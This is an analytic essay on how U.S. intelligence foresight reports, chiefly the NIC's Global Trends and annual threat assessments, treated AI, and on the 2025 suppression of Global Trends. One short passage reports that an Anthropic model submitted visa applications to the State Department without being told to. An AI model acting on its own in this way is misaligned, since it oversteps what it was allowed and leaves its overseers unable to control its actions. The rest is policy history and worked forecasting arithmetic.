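| Scenario | What starts the change | What technology does |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Democracies cooperate on research after the success of COVID-19 vaccines | Brings an economic boom |
| A World Adrift | Many economies never fully recover from the pandemic, and face high debt and repeated climate damage | Fails to solve global problems |
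| Competitive Coexistence | Governments free up trade after years of weak growth | Gives the powers something to compete over and eases some global problems |
| Separate Silos | Job losses, trade disputes, and health and terrorist threats lead states to raise barriers | Helps some blocs support themselves |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Fisheries and harvests fail, causing a global famine | Helps poorer countries adopt clean energy |

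Renaissance of Democracies comes closest to treating a technology as the cause of change. After the vaccines succeed, research institutes, companies and governments in the richer democracies share their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields. Over the next ten years they make a series of breakthroughs, which raise productivity and cause an economic boom. Governments use the money to provide better services, and public trust recovers. China and Russia miss out because repression stifles innovation, and leading scientists and entrepreneurs seek asylum in the United States and Europe.

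Technology is a cause in this scenario, since there would be no boom without the breakthroughs. But the breakthroughs result from cooperation between democracies, and a country's politics largely determines whether it shares in them. The scenario also depends on technological progress in general rather than on any particular technology. AI is only one of several technologies involved, and the NIC could have told almost the same story if AI research had stalled and biotechnology had done especially well.

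Tragedy and Mobilization shows that the NIC could imagine abrupt change that no government had started. In this scenario, warmer, more acidic oceans and changing rainfall cause a famine. Young people across the world then support charities and campaign groups, and Green parties win several European elections between 2034 and 2036. The European Union begins a large international aid programme only after these victories. The NIC called this "bottom-up, revolutionary change". It gave climate change the kind of role that transformative AI would have needed to be treated as a cause of change.

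The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review 2009* (2009) has a similar gap. It adapted the scenarios in the 2025 edition of Global Trends to help the agencies work out what capabilities they would need. The planners used two main uncertainties: how important states would be compared with other actors, and how far the main actors would cooperate. States lose ground in two of the four scenarios, to corporations and huge cities in one and to groups based on identity in the other. The planners treated innovation and technology, like energy or health, as one of several variables to fill in for each scenario.

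In the planners' scenario World Without the West, a coalition led by Russia, China, India and Iran uses its combined scale and its own scientists and engineers to challenge America's technological lead. Technology is one of the things the coalition competes over and a way to judge who is winning. The 2009 planners thus treated the future importance of states as an open question. Neither their scenarios nor those in the 2021 edition are built around the pace of technology.

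### Redrawing the scenarios around AI

The table sorts the 2021 scenarios by relations between the great powers and by the pace of AI.

| | AI brings gradual change | AI transforms society |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers mostly cooperate | Competitive Coexistence; Tragedy and Mobilization | None |
| Great powers are mostly at odds | Renaissance of Democracies; A World Adrift; Separate Silos | None |

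Some of these placements are debatable. In Competitive Coexistence, the United States and China compete for influence and spy on each other's companies, but they trade freely and the risk of a major war is low. Renaissance of Democracies is harder to place because the NIC wrote that rapid technological advances were "transforming the global economy". But it described higher incomes and a better quality of life for only "millions around the globe", out of a population of several billion. In the scenario, emerging economies still need better job skills, and China has an ageing population and too much debt. This sounds more like a long boom than a second industrial revolution. A reader who disagreed could move the scenario to the right-hand column, but the row for cooperation would still have an empty cell.

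Stories for the empty cells would have raised questions that the published ones did not. If the United States and China agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems while existing systems took over most paid work, each government would need a way to inspect the other's data centres, and both would have to fund pensions with few wages left to tax. If the two countries were instead at odds, either might fear that the other was about to build an AI system that could find all its rival's nuclear submarines. The threatened country would have to decide whether to wait, negotiate or sabotage the project.

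The NIC came close to addressing that last problem elsewhere in the 2021 edition. It expected nuclear arsenals to keep deterring attacks "absent major technological change", but none of the scenarios explored what would happen if such a change came. Any small set of scenarios leaves most possibilities out, so an empty cell doesn't prove that the NIC thought the combination impossible. However, an official who prepared carefully for all five scenarios would have prepared only for gradual AI progress.

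### AI in the annual threat assessments

The intelligence community also publishes an Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires. It mainly covers the next year, so it is not a substitute for Global Trends, but comparing editions shows how the agencies' treatment of AI has changed since 2021.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* has chapters on criminals and terrorists, followed by chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agencies judged that China almost certainly (a 95 to 99% chance) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement is about a government's plan, and a similar one could be made about shipbuilding. The judgement about AI could be correct whether the technology in 2030 was much like it was in 2025 or had replaced half the workforce.

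A simple calculation shows how little such a judgement may contribute to a forecast of the technology. Suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 if China has a strategy to lead, and a 28% chance if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) For an analyst who is 97% sure that China has the strategy, the overall chance is:

0.97 × 30% + 0.03 × 28% ≈ 29.9%

An analyst who gave the strategy a 50% chance of existing would arrive at 29%, so being nearly certain about China's plans changes the forecast here by less than one percentage point. If the chance without a strategy were 10%, the nearly certain analyst would arrive at 29.4% and the other at 20%. The judgement about China therefore helps to forecast AI only if Chinese policy strongly affects the pace of research, and working that out requires studying the research.

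The agencies gave AI more attention in their March 2026 assessment, which Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares with the previous two. In 2024 the agencies described AI as entering its "industrial age" and discussed its possible uses in repression and in developing chemical weapons. In 2025 they focused on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and on China's strategy. By 2026, Defense One concluded, they were treating AI less as a separate capability than as a force that affected all the other threats.

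Most of the new material on AI in the U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) assessment still casts it as a tool. The assessment devoted two pages to technological challenges, covering AI and quantum computing, and called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". It discussed AI's effects on weapons, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and repeated that China aims to lead by 2030. It also applied the idea of a first-mover advantage to both AI and quantum computing. The two technologies work very differently and could affect society in very different ways, but they are alike in that the United States and China both want to lead in them.

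One sentence comes closer to treating AI as a danger in itself. The agencies wrote that it was essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines". They also wanted engineers to reduce the risks of autonomous AI before anyone deployed it widely. But the two pages on technology contain no explanation of how people might lose control, no estimate of how likely that is, and no warning signs. AI was also not on the list of top concerns for the American homeland, which included drug trafficking, migration, terrorism and competition between major powers.

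The short horizon is only a partial excuse. In the same assessment, the agencies projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the homeland would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They were willing to publish a number for foreign governments' weapons nine years ahead. AI progress is harder to measure than missile counts, but they could have given a range or a verbal likelihood.

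Later in 2026, an Anthropic model submitted harmless visa applications to the State Department, though no government had told it to. An analyst who saw AI as a tool in rivalry between states, and looked only for foreign governments using it, would have had no reason to expect this.

### Possible explanations

One explanation for the focus on states is that most NIC officers covered a region or country, as eight of the 14 did in 2011, and one would expect them to write about governments. The 2021 edition offers some support for this, because its longest chapter is a 21-page set of regional forecasts. But the officers' assignments don't explain why the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the edition and whose job was to look at the long term, left the pace of AI out of its scenario questions.

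The readers' interests explain the layout better than the officers' assignments do, at least for the annual assessments. In her 2026 opening statement to the Senate, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy (Gabbard 2026). Between 2025 and 2026, the agencies stopped giving each major rival its own chapter, moved most coverage of individual countries into a regional section and gave technology a section of its own. If the officers' assignments had determined the layout, it should have changed more slowly. However, the Director's office was also cutting staff over the same period, which may also have contributed to the change.

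The NIC wrote Global Trends for people drafting a national security strategy. A report about China will seem more useful to them than one about a technology, because they can negotiate with China. That is a poor reason to leave the technology out, since a strategy also has to deal with other things nobody can negotiate with, such as the droughts and pandemics that Global Trends covered.

Another possibility is that intelligence sources are better at revealing what governments intend than where research is heading. An intercepted message may reveal what a minister plans to do next year, but not when researchers will solve a problem if they don't know themselves. This helps explain why analysts could be so sure about China's strategy in 2025, but explains much less about Global Trends, which relied on academics, businesses and public data.

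Fuerth, the former official who wrote about the NIC's blind spots, blamed the way governments argue. He thought foresight needs both documentation and inspiration, but that government strongly favours documentation and discounts vision unless it comes from the top. Foresight then starts to resemble academic writing, in which people argue through footnotes. He objected that citations can't prove a claim about the future, because they are about what has already happened.

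The NIC's choice of structural forces fits his argument, since it depended partly on the available data. The planners of 2009 had relied even more on existing material. They assembled an "official future" from about 20 documents, mostly government plans and strategies, so that they could challenge it. One of the assumptions they found was that historical lessons would guide how the United States adapts.

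But a preference for documentation evidently did not prevent the NIC from inventing dramatic events for its scenarios. In Tragedy and Mobilization, rumours of a bread shortage spread on social media, and thousands of people die in three days of violence in Philadelphia. In A World Adrift, Taiwan's government gives in to Chinese pressure and begins talks on unification by 2035.

The demand for footnotes may have influenced which imagined developments seemed respectable. No modern famine has been as widespread as the one in the scenario, but an author can cite climate models and records of past harvests to show how one could happen. An author in 2021 could have cited growth in computing power or surveys of AI researchers, but would have had to make a much larger leap from that evidence to a transformed society. Fuerth's argument therefore explains the different treatment of climate change and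 AI better than the other explanations, although no account of the drafting shows that anyone proposed an AI scenario and was asked for footnotes.

### Politics and technology warning

The NIC could reply that politics decides how people use a technology. Governments can use the same nuclear physics to build power stations or bombs. Similarly, in the 2021 edition's Renaissance of Democracies scenario, AI helps to pay for better public services, while in Separate Silos it helps some trading blocs survive without the rest of the world. If the same technology can contribute to different outcomes, officials have good reason to study the politics, which they can influence.

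This argument is strong when governments have time to choose, but how much time they have depends partly on the pace of the technology. Suppose AI will eventually replace 30% of existing jobs, and a country can retrain 2% of its workers a year. If the change takes 30 years, it affects 1% of jobs a year and the country can cope. If it takes three years, the country will have retrained 6% of its workers and left 24% without help. The politics and the retraining programme are the same in both cases, and only the speed of the technology differs. Better politics might have produced a larger programme, but only if officials had known beforehand that they might need one.

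A more practical reply is that other parts of the government were responsible for technology warning. The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, addressed the first recommendation of *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) to the Defense Intelligence Agency's Technology Warning Division and similar units in other agencies. The council found that research was spreading beyond the United States and that small start-ups had become especially important. It concluded that the American defence establishment was "no longer in the driver's seat" for militarily relevant innovation. So the agencies had advice to look beyond government laboratories 16 years before the 2021 edition of Global Trends.

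Five years later, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advised on how to build a forecasting system that would run continuously instead of producing a report every few years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office and the Pentagon's research directorate had requested the study. The system would suggest alternative futures and give decision-makers more time to respond. In describing the study, the National Academies called technological innovations "key causal agents of surprise and disruption", a role the NIC's scenarios had not given AI.

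A system like this could have supplied forecasts during the four years between editions of Global Trends, and the NIC could have used them to choose which technologies to write scenarios about. In a second report for the same sponsors, the National Research Council committee treated understanding a technology's disruptive effects as essential to a useful forecast. It is unclear whether the sponsors ever built the system. It would have needed a permanent owner and a budget, which the agencies' classified prediction market eventually lost.

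The sponsors' interests would also have limited the system's scope. They commissioned the study partly because American forces had faced adversaries who used technologies that people don't usually think of as weapons. A forecasting system designed for that problem might have given early warning of AI-guided drones but missed a technology whose main effect was to replace office workers.

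## Dependence on the officials who receive the report

The sponsors of a forecasting system decide what it will look for. The officials who receive an intelligence report have even more power over it, because they can ask for changes, stop its publication or ignore it. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, held back the next edition of Global Trends and moved to abolish the group that wrote it. The norms of intelligence writing may exist partly to keep such officials content, but they did not do so in this case.

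### Pressure, suppression and neglect

Analytic independence is analysts' freedom to report what they conclude from the evidence, even when it doesn't suit the officials they work for. It doesn't include the freedom to choose subjects. A Director who moves analysts from fisheries to drug cartels may be making a mistake, but the analysts are still free to report what they find about cartels.

Officials can press analysts to change their conclusions. In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) judged that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted a claim President Trump had made when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), wrote to intelligence officials in April that the assessment needed "some rewriting" and more analysis "so this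 document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

Common Dreams reported that in May Gabbard fired the NIC's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had previously directed the Strategic Futures Group. PBS quoted Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the President. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later gave a different reason, that the NIC's former leaders had leaked classified information to reporters. New administrations also often replace senior officials. The chief of staff's message is therefore better evidence of pressure than the firings, because he gave a political purpose.

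Officials who control publication can withhold analysts' conclusions from readers without changing them. The CIA, for example, withdrew several finished assessments, including one on women who recruit for violent white extremist groups. A senior official dismissed them as products of diversity policy, but Lawfare pointed out that they dealt with subjects such as human rights crackdowns and extremist recruitment.

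Neglect needs no decision at all. Officials receive a report, perhaps even praise it, and then do what they would have done anyway.

| Threat | Formal protection for Global Trends | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on conclusions | The 2004 law and Directive 203 | Messages or drafts that become public |
| Control over publication | None | A missing edition |
| Neglect | None | Policy that ignores a published warning |

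### What happened to the 2025 edition

The NIC had been due to publish an edition in 2025, and its staff had completed a draft, which Gabbard's team reviewed. On 20 August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0, which it said would help the office provide "objective, unbiased, timely intelligence". Gabbard told staff the same day that she would eliminate the Strategic Futures Group and a panel of outside advisers, the External Research Council. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, the office had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and planned to keep about 1,300.

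Her office gave its reasons in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. It said the group's main job was to produce Global Trends every four years, but the group had neglected its purpose, and members of the "deep state" (a supposed network of officials working against the elected government) had used it to promote a partisan agenda. The office also said the 2025 draft violated professional tradecraft standards to advance an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

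Cost does not seem to have been a particular reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI estimated that shrinking three other centres would save $7 million, $29 million and $10 million, and that closing the National Intelligence University would save $40 million, but it gave no figure for the group.

The charge about tradecraft is serious, and a reviewer could test it against Directive 203 by looking for passages that hid an assumption or ignored an alternative. ODNI did not name a rule or quote a passage. The only review it mentioned was by Gabbard's own team, not by the community's analytic ombuds.

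The charge about the President's priorities is harder to defend as a complaint about quality. A Director can reasonably have analysts spend their time on what the President cares about most. But Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit an agenda, so contradicting the President's views does not by itself make a draft biased. To establish bias, ODNI would have needed to show that the authors had distorted the evidence.

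Former officials suggested another motive, telling The New York Times that the climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and said the attack on its staff was offensive.

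These critics had served earlier administrations or opposed the cuts, but some circumstantial evidence supports their account. The 2021 edition treated the environment as one of its four structural forces, so the 2025 draft probably discussed it too. The intelligence agencies also left climate change out of their annual list of threats in March 2025. According to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025), Gabbard said she had not told them to avoid it and had focused the assessment on the most direct threats. The Center for Climate & Security (2026), which wants the agencies to study climate risks, nevertheless saw the omissions and the closure as parts of one policy. It also warned that the government was losing its ability to analyse other long-term trends, including AI.

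Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, called the accusations against the group "nonsensical" in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that the group's work is probably more detached from current policy debates than anything else the agencies produce, except narrow technical studies, such as those on the range of an artillery piece. The authors look 15 to 20 years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions.

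Pillar's argument makes a partisan plot less plausible, but it is based on earlier editions, and the 2025 draft may have differed from them. Staying out of policy also protects a report less than he implied. A forecast that seas will rise and harvests will fail contains no policy recommendation, but a President who wants to expand oil production may still see it as an attack.

Without seeing the draft, nobody outside government can tell whether it broke the tradecraft rules, whether Gabbard's team disliked it because of climate change, or how it covered AI. AI had progressed rapidly for several years before the draft was written, so there was more reason than in 2021 to include a scenario about transformative AI. If the draft included one, Gabbard suppressed a warning, but the country lost much less on this subject if the draft again treated AI as a tool of states. The Venezuela assessment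 became public through an open-records request, and someone could request the Global Trends draft the same way, though agencies can often refuse to release drafts.

### After Gabbard

Press accounts differ on how final the decision was. Pillar wrote that Gabbard had killed the edition, while Intelligence Online's *'Refuse illegal orders'* (2025) said she had suspended its release. In its statement, ODNI condemned the draft and closed the group but did not rule out publishing the text, so a later Director could still do so.

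ODNI does not appear to have released the draft or revived the series since Gabbard left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, who replaced her temporarily, continued the cuts. A source said that the people affected had no tasks or outdated ones (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). On 28 July Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Director the same day (Law360, *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton As National Intelligence Chief*).

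Clayton had told senators that ODNI should be "fairly lean" and act like a board of directors for the agencies. MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to restore three centres that Gabbard had merged into other offices. Her request did not include the Strategic Futures Group. Clayton promised only to assess whether the three centres needed more resources.

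The Strategic Futures Group's mandate may have remained in force after the group was abolished. Mathew Burrows, who drafted several editions of Global Trends, set up the NIC's Long Range Analysis Unit in 2005, and the Stimson Center's *Mathew Burrows* identifies it as the unit later called the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI still listed Directive 207, which provides for such a unit, eight months after announcing the group's abolition, so a Director who wanted to restore long-range analysis would have a written basis for it. Finding the people would be harder because the staff have dispersed, and Straight Arrow News noted that a new team would have to compile a vast amount of data. The NIC was also in poor condition. Within a year of the May 2025 firings it had lost another chairman, even though he shared Gabbard's views, according to Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh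 momentum from World Cup* (2026).

### A shorter horizon for research

In the same reorganisation, Gabbard directed IARPA, the research agency that had funded the forecasting tournament, to invest in "actionable solutions" to near-term problems rather than in what ODNI called "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' work.

The instruction could help some research. An agency ordered to solve practical problems might have tried harder to keep the classified prediction market going. Research that asks short-range questions, like the tournament, could also still qualify.

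Research on forecasting over decades would be much harder to justify. An experiment comparing ways of making 20-year forecasts would take 20 years to produce a final result, and until then nobody could be sure of its relevance. ODNI did not name any project that IARPA had to stop, so the instruction shows what Gabbard preferred but not how much research it ended.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's main remaining public assessment is its annual one, which looks one year ahead. It may have survived the reorganisation because Congress requires it, but the law did not determine its contents, since the agencies could leave climate change out.

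### Why elected leaders discount foresight

Even if Gabbard had published the 2025 edition, the President might have ignored it. Fuerth blamed policymakers more than the NIC and gave several reasons why they neglect foresight.

Candidates win elections by sounding certain about policy, so the winner often takes office with less freedom to change course. Presenting alternative futures implies that the President is unsure what will happen, which is hard for a politician to admit. If Fuerth is right, the incoming Presidents for whom the NIC wrote Global Trends were also the ones most committed to their campaign promises.

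Fuerth also blamed the demands of the moment and a natural tendency to discount the future, meaning to give less weight to a gain or loss the later it comes. Suppose a government can spend 30 now to avoid a certain loss of 100 in 20 years. Someone who discounts by 3% a year values the loss at:

100 / 1.03²⁰ ≈ 55

That person should support the spending. But at 10% a year, the same loss is worth only about 15 today, so doing nothing seems sensible. A President who expects to leave office within eight years may discount even more heavily, since a successor will get the blame.

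Leaders who do use foresight often use it to deal with a crisis that has already begun. Fuerth accepted that it can help show the later effects of an emergency decision, but he thought its real value was in avoiding the crisis. Such a success is hard to notice because there is nothing to photograph when a government prevents a famine, whereas aid arriving during one makes the news.

Fuerth drew on his experience in government and offered no measurements. His account doesn't apply equally to all officials. Burrows (2021) wrote in *How the US Does Foresight* that the military had the best record of using foresight. Weapons can take many years to build, so the Pentagon has to persuade Congress that it will need them in the 2030s or later. Defence planners have used scenarios in their regular strategy reviews, and the White House has typically consulted Global Trends for the National Security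 Strategy.

The military's interest suggests that officials pay attention to a long-range report when they have a long-range decision to make. Such a decision also gives them a motive to prefer some forecasts to others. For example, a general who wants a new bomber needs a forecast in which the bomber is useful. Military planners might read a chapter on AI-guided missiles closely and skip one on unemployment among office workers.

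Burrows nevertheless concluded that the government had never fully built foresight into its decisions. He thought doing so would take a President's leadership, and named only Eisenhower and Reagan as post-war Presidents who had made comparable reforms. Eisenhower had officials draft and debate rival Cold War strategies in an exercise called Project Solarium. In 1982 Reagan ordered a secret planning effort that guided policy through both his terms.

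Burrows's main example of neglect is the pandemic. He pointed out that two editions of Global Trends and the President's daily intelligence briefings had described the human and economic damage a pandemic could cause, and he blamed the country's lack of preparation on Trump's refusal to listen. But Burrows was the principal author of both editions, and the series had been vague about a pandemic's size and likelihood. These weaknesses make the pandemic a poor test of neglect, though Trump may well have ignored a better warning too.

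Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, argued in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that foresight can fail because the analysis is poor or because decision-makers aren't receptive, and that receptivity matters more. His examples of analyses that proved correct include a 1990 American Estimate on the break-up of Yugoslavia and a 2009 European Union paper with a scenario resembling the Arab uprisings. In 2020 German intelligence judged that a return to Taliban rule was Afghanistan's most likely longer-term future.

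Meyer also listed many failures of analysis. Western services missed how events in one country would affect its neighbours and underestimated the effect of new communication technologies. Friends sometimes surprised them more than enemies did, as when Ukraine resisted Russia's full-scale invasion. Meyer did not count the failures of analysis or the correct warnings that leaders ignored, so his examples show that both occur but not which is more common. Correct warnings that leaders ignored may also be easier to remember than false ones that they rightly ignored.

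His explanation of poor receptivity is more useful. The most valuable foresight disrupts existing policy and may expose a weakness that leaders lack the money or political support to fix. They then have a reason to hide the weakness. Neglect and suppression can therefore have the same cause. A leader can ignore an inconvenient report that few people have read, but may want to stop one that journalists will quote.

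Meyer wanted analysts to describe opportunities as well as threats, so that readers would feel able to act and would not tire of warnings. Fuerth was less hopeful, because he observed that policymakers accept foresight as a way to detect risks but tend to leave opportunities to entrepreneurs. An author writing about AI could cover both opportunities and threats by describing how a government might use faster medical research and what it would need to do about lost jobs. However, a President who wanted only good news could still quote the part about medical research and leave out the job losses.

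### Whether caution protects a report

An editor who fears the report will be cancelled has a reason to follow the norms. Inoffensive wording gives officials less to object to, saying nothing about American policy avoids a quarrel with the White House, and scenarios without probabilities are hard to call wrong. A warning about another country's plans may also seem safer than one about a technology that American companies are building.

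Writing less frankly can be worthwhile if it makes officials more likely to publish. Suppose a frank edition is worth 10 to its readers and a cautious one 6. If officials publish every cautious edition but only half of the frank ones, caution gives an average value of 6 and frankness 5. But if officials object to the subject rather than the wording, they may publish half of either kind, in which case caution gives an average of 3 and frankness still gives 5.

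The 2025 case makes the second situation more plausible. If the former officials were right about the role of climate change, neutral wording would not have saved the draft unless the authors had also left out the subject, which none of the four norms requires. But one suppressed edition can't prove that caution is useless, particularly when nobody can read it to see how cautious it was. A franker draft might also have got its authors into trouble sooner.

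The seven published editions are weaker evidence for caution than they seem. Presidents of both parties tolerated them, but the NIC published the 2017 edition shortly before Trump first took office and the 2021 edition after he had left. Gabbard was therefore the first Trump-appointed Director who had to decide whether to release one.

The NIC could guard against suppression by publishing before a new President takes office, as it did in December 2000, November 2008 and January 2017. If it had published the 2025 edition before the inauguration, Gabbard could have disowned it but could not have kept the public from reading it. However, a new President may dismiss such a report as the predecessor's work and ignore it.

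Readers who need the report may protect it better than cautious wording does. William Walldorf, a political scientist quoted by Defense Priorities, said Gabbard's tenure showed how easily an organisation without a clear mission and impact becomes politicised. He was talking about ODNI as a whole, but ODNI made the Strategic Futures Group sound dispensable by describing it as an office that mainly wrote one report every four years. If the Pentagon had depended on annual updates to plan its spending, a Director would have had to explain to the Secretary of Defense why they were ending.

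Firings can also frighten the staff who keep their jobs. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argued that firings and the loss of security clearances were teaching intelligence staff that only silence would keep them employed. Analysts who believe this will avoid even subjects that no Director has forbidden. AI could easily become one of those subjects, since Clayton also runs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

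### Other homes for long-range forecasting

Fuerth suggested the NIC could keep writing its own reports and also act as an honest broker rather than a gatekeeper, making sure policymakers saw competing approaches fairly represented. The NIC would tell a President which forecasts existed and how widely experts shared them, without having to agree with any. For example, it could pass on a forecast that American AI companies would transform the economy, even if its own officers thought the claim exaggerated.

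An honest broker would avoid some of the difficulties of seeking agreement because it would not have to combine ten opinions into one. Fuerth recognised that the NIC might need to broaden its view of which topics are relevant and who should take part. But the arrangement would still depend on the Director, who could remove outside forecasts he or she disliked just as easily as chapters.

| Home | Access | Independence | Audience |
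|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Secret and public information | Limited by the Director | President and departments; the public if the Director agrees |
| White House | The same, plus the President's plans | None from the President | President and staff |
| Congress | Hearings and some secret information | Strong against the President, weak against congressional leaders | Legislators and the public |
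| Think tank | Public information and outside experts | Strong against government, weaker against donors | Anyone who chooses to read it |

A White House unit would be closest to the decisions. Fuerth's plan for one relied on existing presidential powers, so it did not need Congress to act. He admitted that constant crises could crowd it out, and a President who disliked its forecasts could close it. Several foreign governments have nevertheless kept foresight work going at the centre of government. Fuerth considered Singapore's arguably the most advanced, and both he and Meyer mentioned Finland.

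Congress could protect a foresight unit from the President, but it has closed two of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future (1976 to 1994). Newt Gingrich and Al Gore were early leaders of the clearinghouse, and Gingrich later played a key part in closing both bodies. Fuerth doubted that Congress would create a true successor to the Office of Technology Assessment unless the lack of one caused the country a major loss. He also wanted any successor to cover more than technology, because technology's effects depend on the economy and society.

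A think tank such as the Atlantic Council can publish without anyone's permission. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports the council's survey of 447 strategy and foresight experts from 72 countries. Of these, 7% expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 44% thought NATO would no longer exist in its current form. By the same year, 58% expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities at any task. The NIC had been more cautious about both American power and AI.

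The 58% is the share of respondents who expected the technology, not a probability that it will arrive. Suppose those respondents thought on average that it had a 60% chance, and the rest gave it 10%. The average probability would be:

0.58 × 60% + 0.42 × 10% = 39%

If the two groups instead gave it 90% and 40%, the average would be 69%. An official would want to know which split is closer to the truth but couldn't tell from the published percentage, which fits both. The respondents were also mostly over 50 and were not chosen for their knowledge of AI.

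The Atlantic Council printed objections from named specialists beside the results. One of its own technology directors doubted that current methods were certain to lead to artificial general intelligence. Two of its economists called the majority "very likely wrong" to expect China's economy to overtake America's by 2036, because at 2025 growth rates it would do so in 2041. Readers could see both the majority view and the reasons against it, which they usually could not do in Global Trends.

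Losing access to secrets would matter little for most 20-year questions, since the NIC relied heavily on outsiders for those anyway. Finding readers is a bigger problem, because no President has to read a think tank's survey and the think tank can't require the Pentagon or the State Department to respond. Donors may also influence the choice of subjects. Meyer complained that some think-tank writers produce scenarios to suit their clients, and that the public can't easily tell these scenarios from careful research.

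The work would be harder to stop if it had more than one institutional home. Suppose each home has a 10% chance of failing to publish in any four-year cycle. With one home, the chance of at least one missing report over five cycles is about 41%. With two homes that fail independently, the chance that both miss the same cycle at least once is about 5%. Independence is a much better assumption for a government office and a privately funded institute. It wouldn't hold for an NIC report and a White House unit, because the same President could end both. ODNI gave "Eliminate Redundancy" as a goal of its reorganisation, but some redundancy is worth paying for when one official can suppress a report.

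## Whether the reports warned of transformative AI, and whether anyone else did

Nobody suppressed the 2012, 2017 or 2021 edition of Global Trends, so readers got whatever warning about AI the National Intelligence Council (NIC) was willing to publish. To count as a warning of transformative AI, an edition had to name it, state how likely it was, give a date or signs to watch for, appear in time and reach someone able to act. If an edition met few of these criteria, that alone would not show that the norms of intelligence writing were to blame, because the NIC may have believed what most people believed about AI. Forecasters who did not work under those norms offer a comparison.

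### Robots and 3D printing in 2012

In *Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, the NIC sorted the most important new technologies into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. AI did not have a group of its own. The passages closest to the subject dealt with robots, driverless vehicles and ways to handle large amounts of data. The NIC expected robots to replace people in some factories.

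Burrows described a "third industrial revolution" of roughly the scale the first condition requires, but he attributed it to 3D printing and robotics. The edition's box of "black swans" listed solar storms and a reformed Iran, but not AI. Since the NIC had not named transformative AI, it gave no likelihood or date for it.

This is easy to excuse. Only a couple of months earlier, three researchers at the University of Toronto had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, the kind of system that most later AI has built on. Few people outside the field understood what the result meant, and the draft must have been nearly finished by then.

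### Jobs, taxes and existential risk in 2017

Four years later, in the 2017 edition, the National Intelligence Council took AI much more seriously, at least as a threat to employment. It wrote that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust. It thought they threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", including white-collar work, and might close off the route by which poor countries have usually developed. It added that if machines replace workers and hold down wages, income tax revenue will grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink, and governments may turn to taxes on consumption.

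Here AI causes a problem for governments rather than serving as their tool, but the passage leaves out the scale of AI's effects. In an annex, the NIC reported that experts disagreed about new technologies in general. Some expected a productivity revolution, while others expected much smaller gains than those of the second industrial revolution, from the 1870s to the early twentieth century. The NIC did not take a side, though elsewhere in the annexes it suggested that gains in advanced countries might be modest or slow to arrive. A careful reader would have learned that some experts took an economic revolution seriously, but not that AI in particular might bring one.

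The strongest language was about danger. The National Intelligence Council wrote that existential risks from some new technologies "are real", and named AI alongside synthetic biology and genome editing. It added that without regulatory standards AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it remained less capable than human intellect. "Likely" is a term on the intelligence community's probability scale, so the sentence does give a likelihood. But nobody could check the forecast, because "inherently dangerous" is vague enough to describe cars as well.

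Neither sentence has a date. The NIC had even dropped the year from the edition's title, which its chairman, Gregory Treverton, said would convey "a false precision". (The authors were less shy in fiction. One of the invented news stories in the same edition, about a hacker who paralyses online shopping, is dated 19 November 2018.)

The NIC also described a "near-term imperative" to set safety standards for information technology, biotechnology and new materials. That comes close to recommending a policy, which Directive 203 forbids, but no reviewer seems to have removed it.

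### General AI in the 2021 edition

In its 2021 technology chapter, the National Intelligence Council defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible future system that may match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn. A chart shows machine intelligence rising from 1970 to 2060, with autopilots, antilock brakes, spam filters and driverless cars as examples of narrow AI. A separate area for machines that match or exceed human intelligence has the label "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The chart extends 20 years past the report's own horizon but gives no range of dates for AGI.

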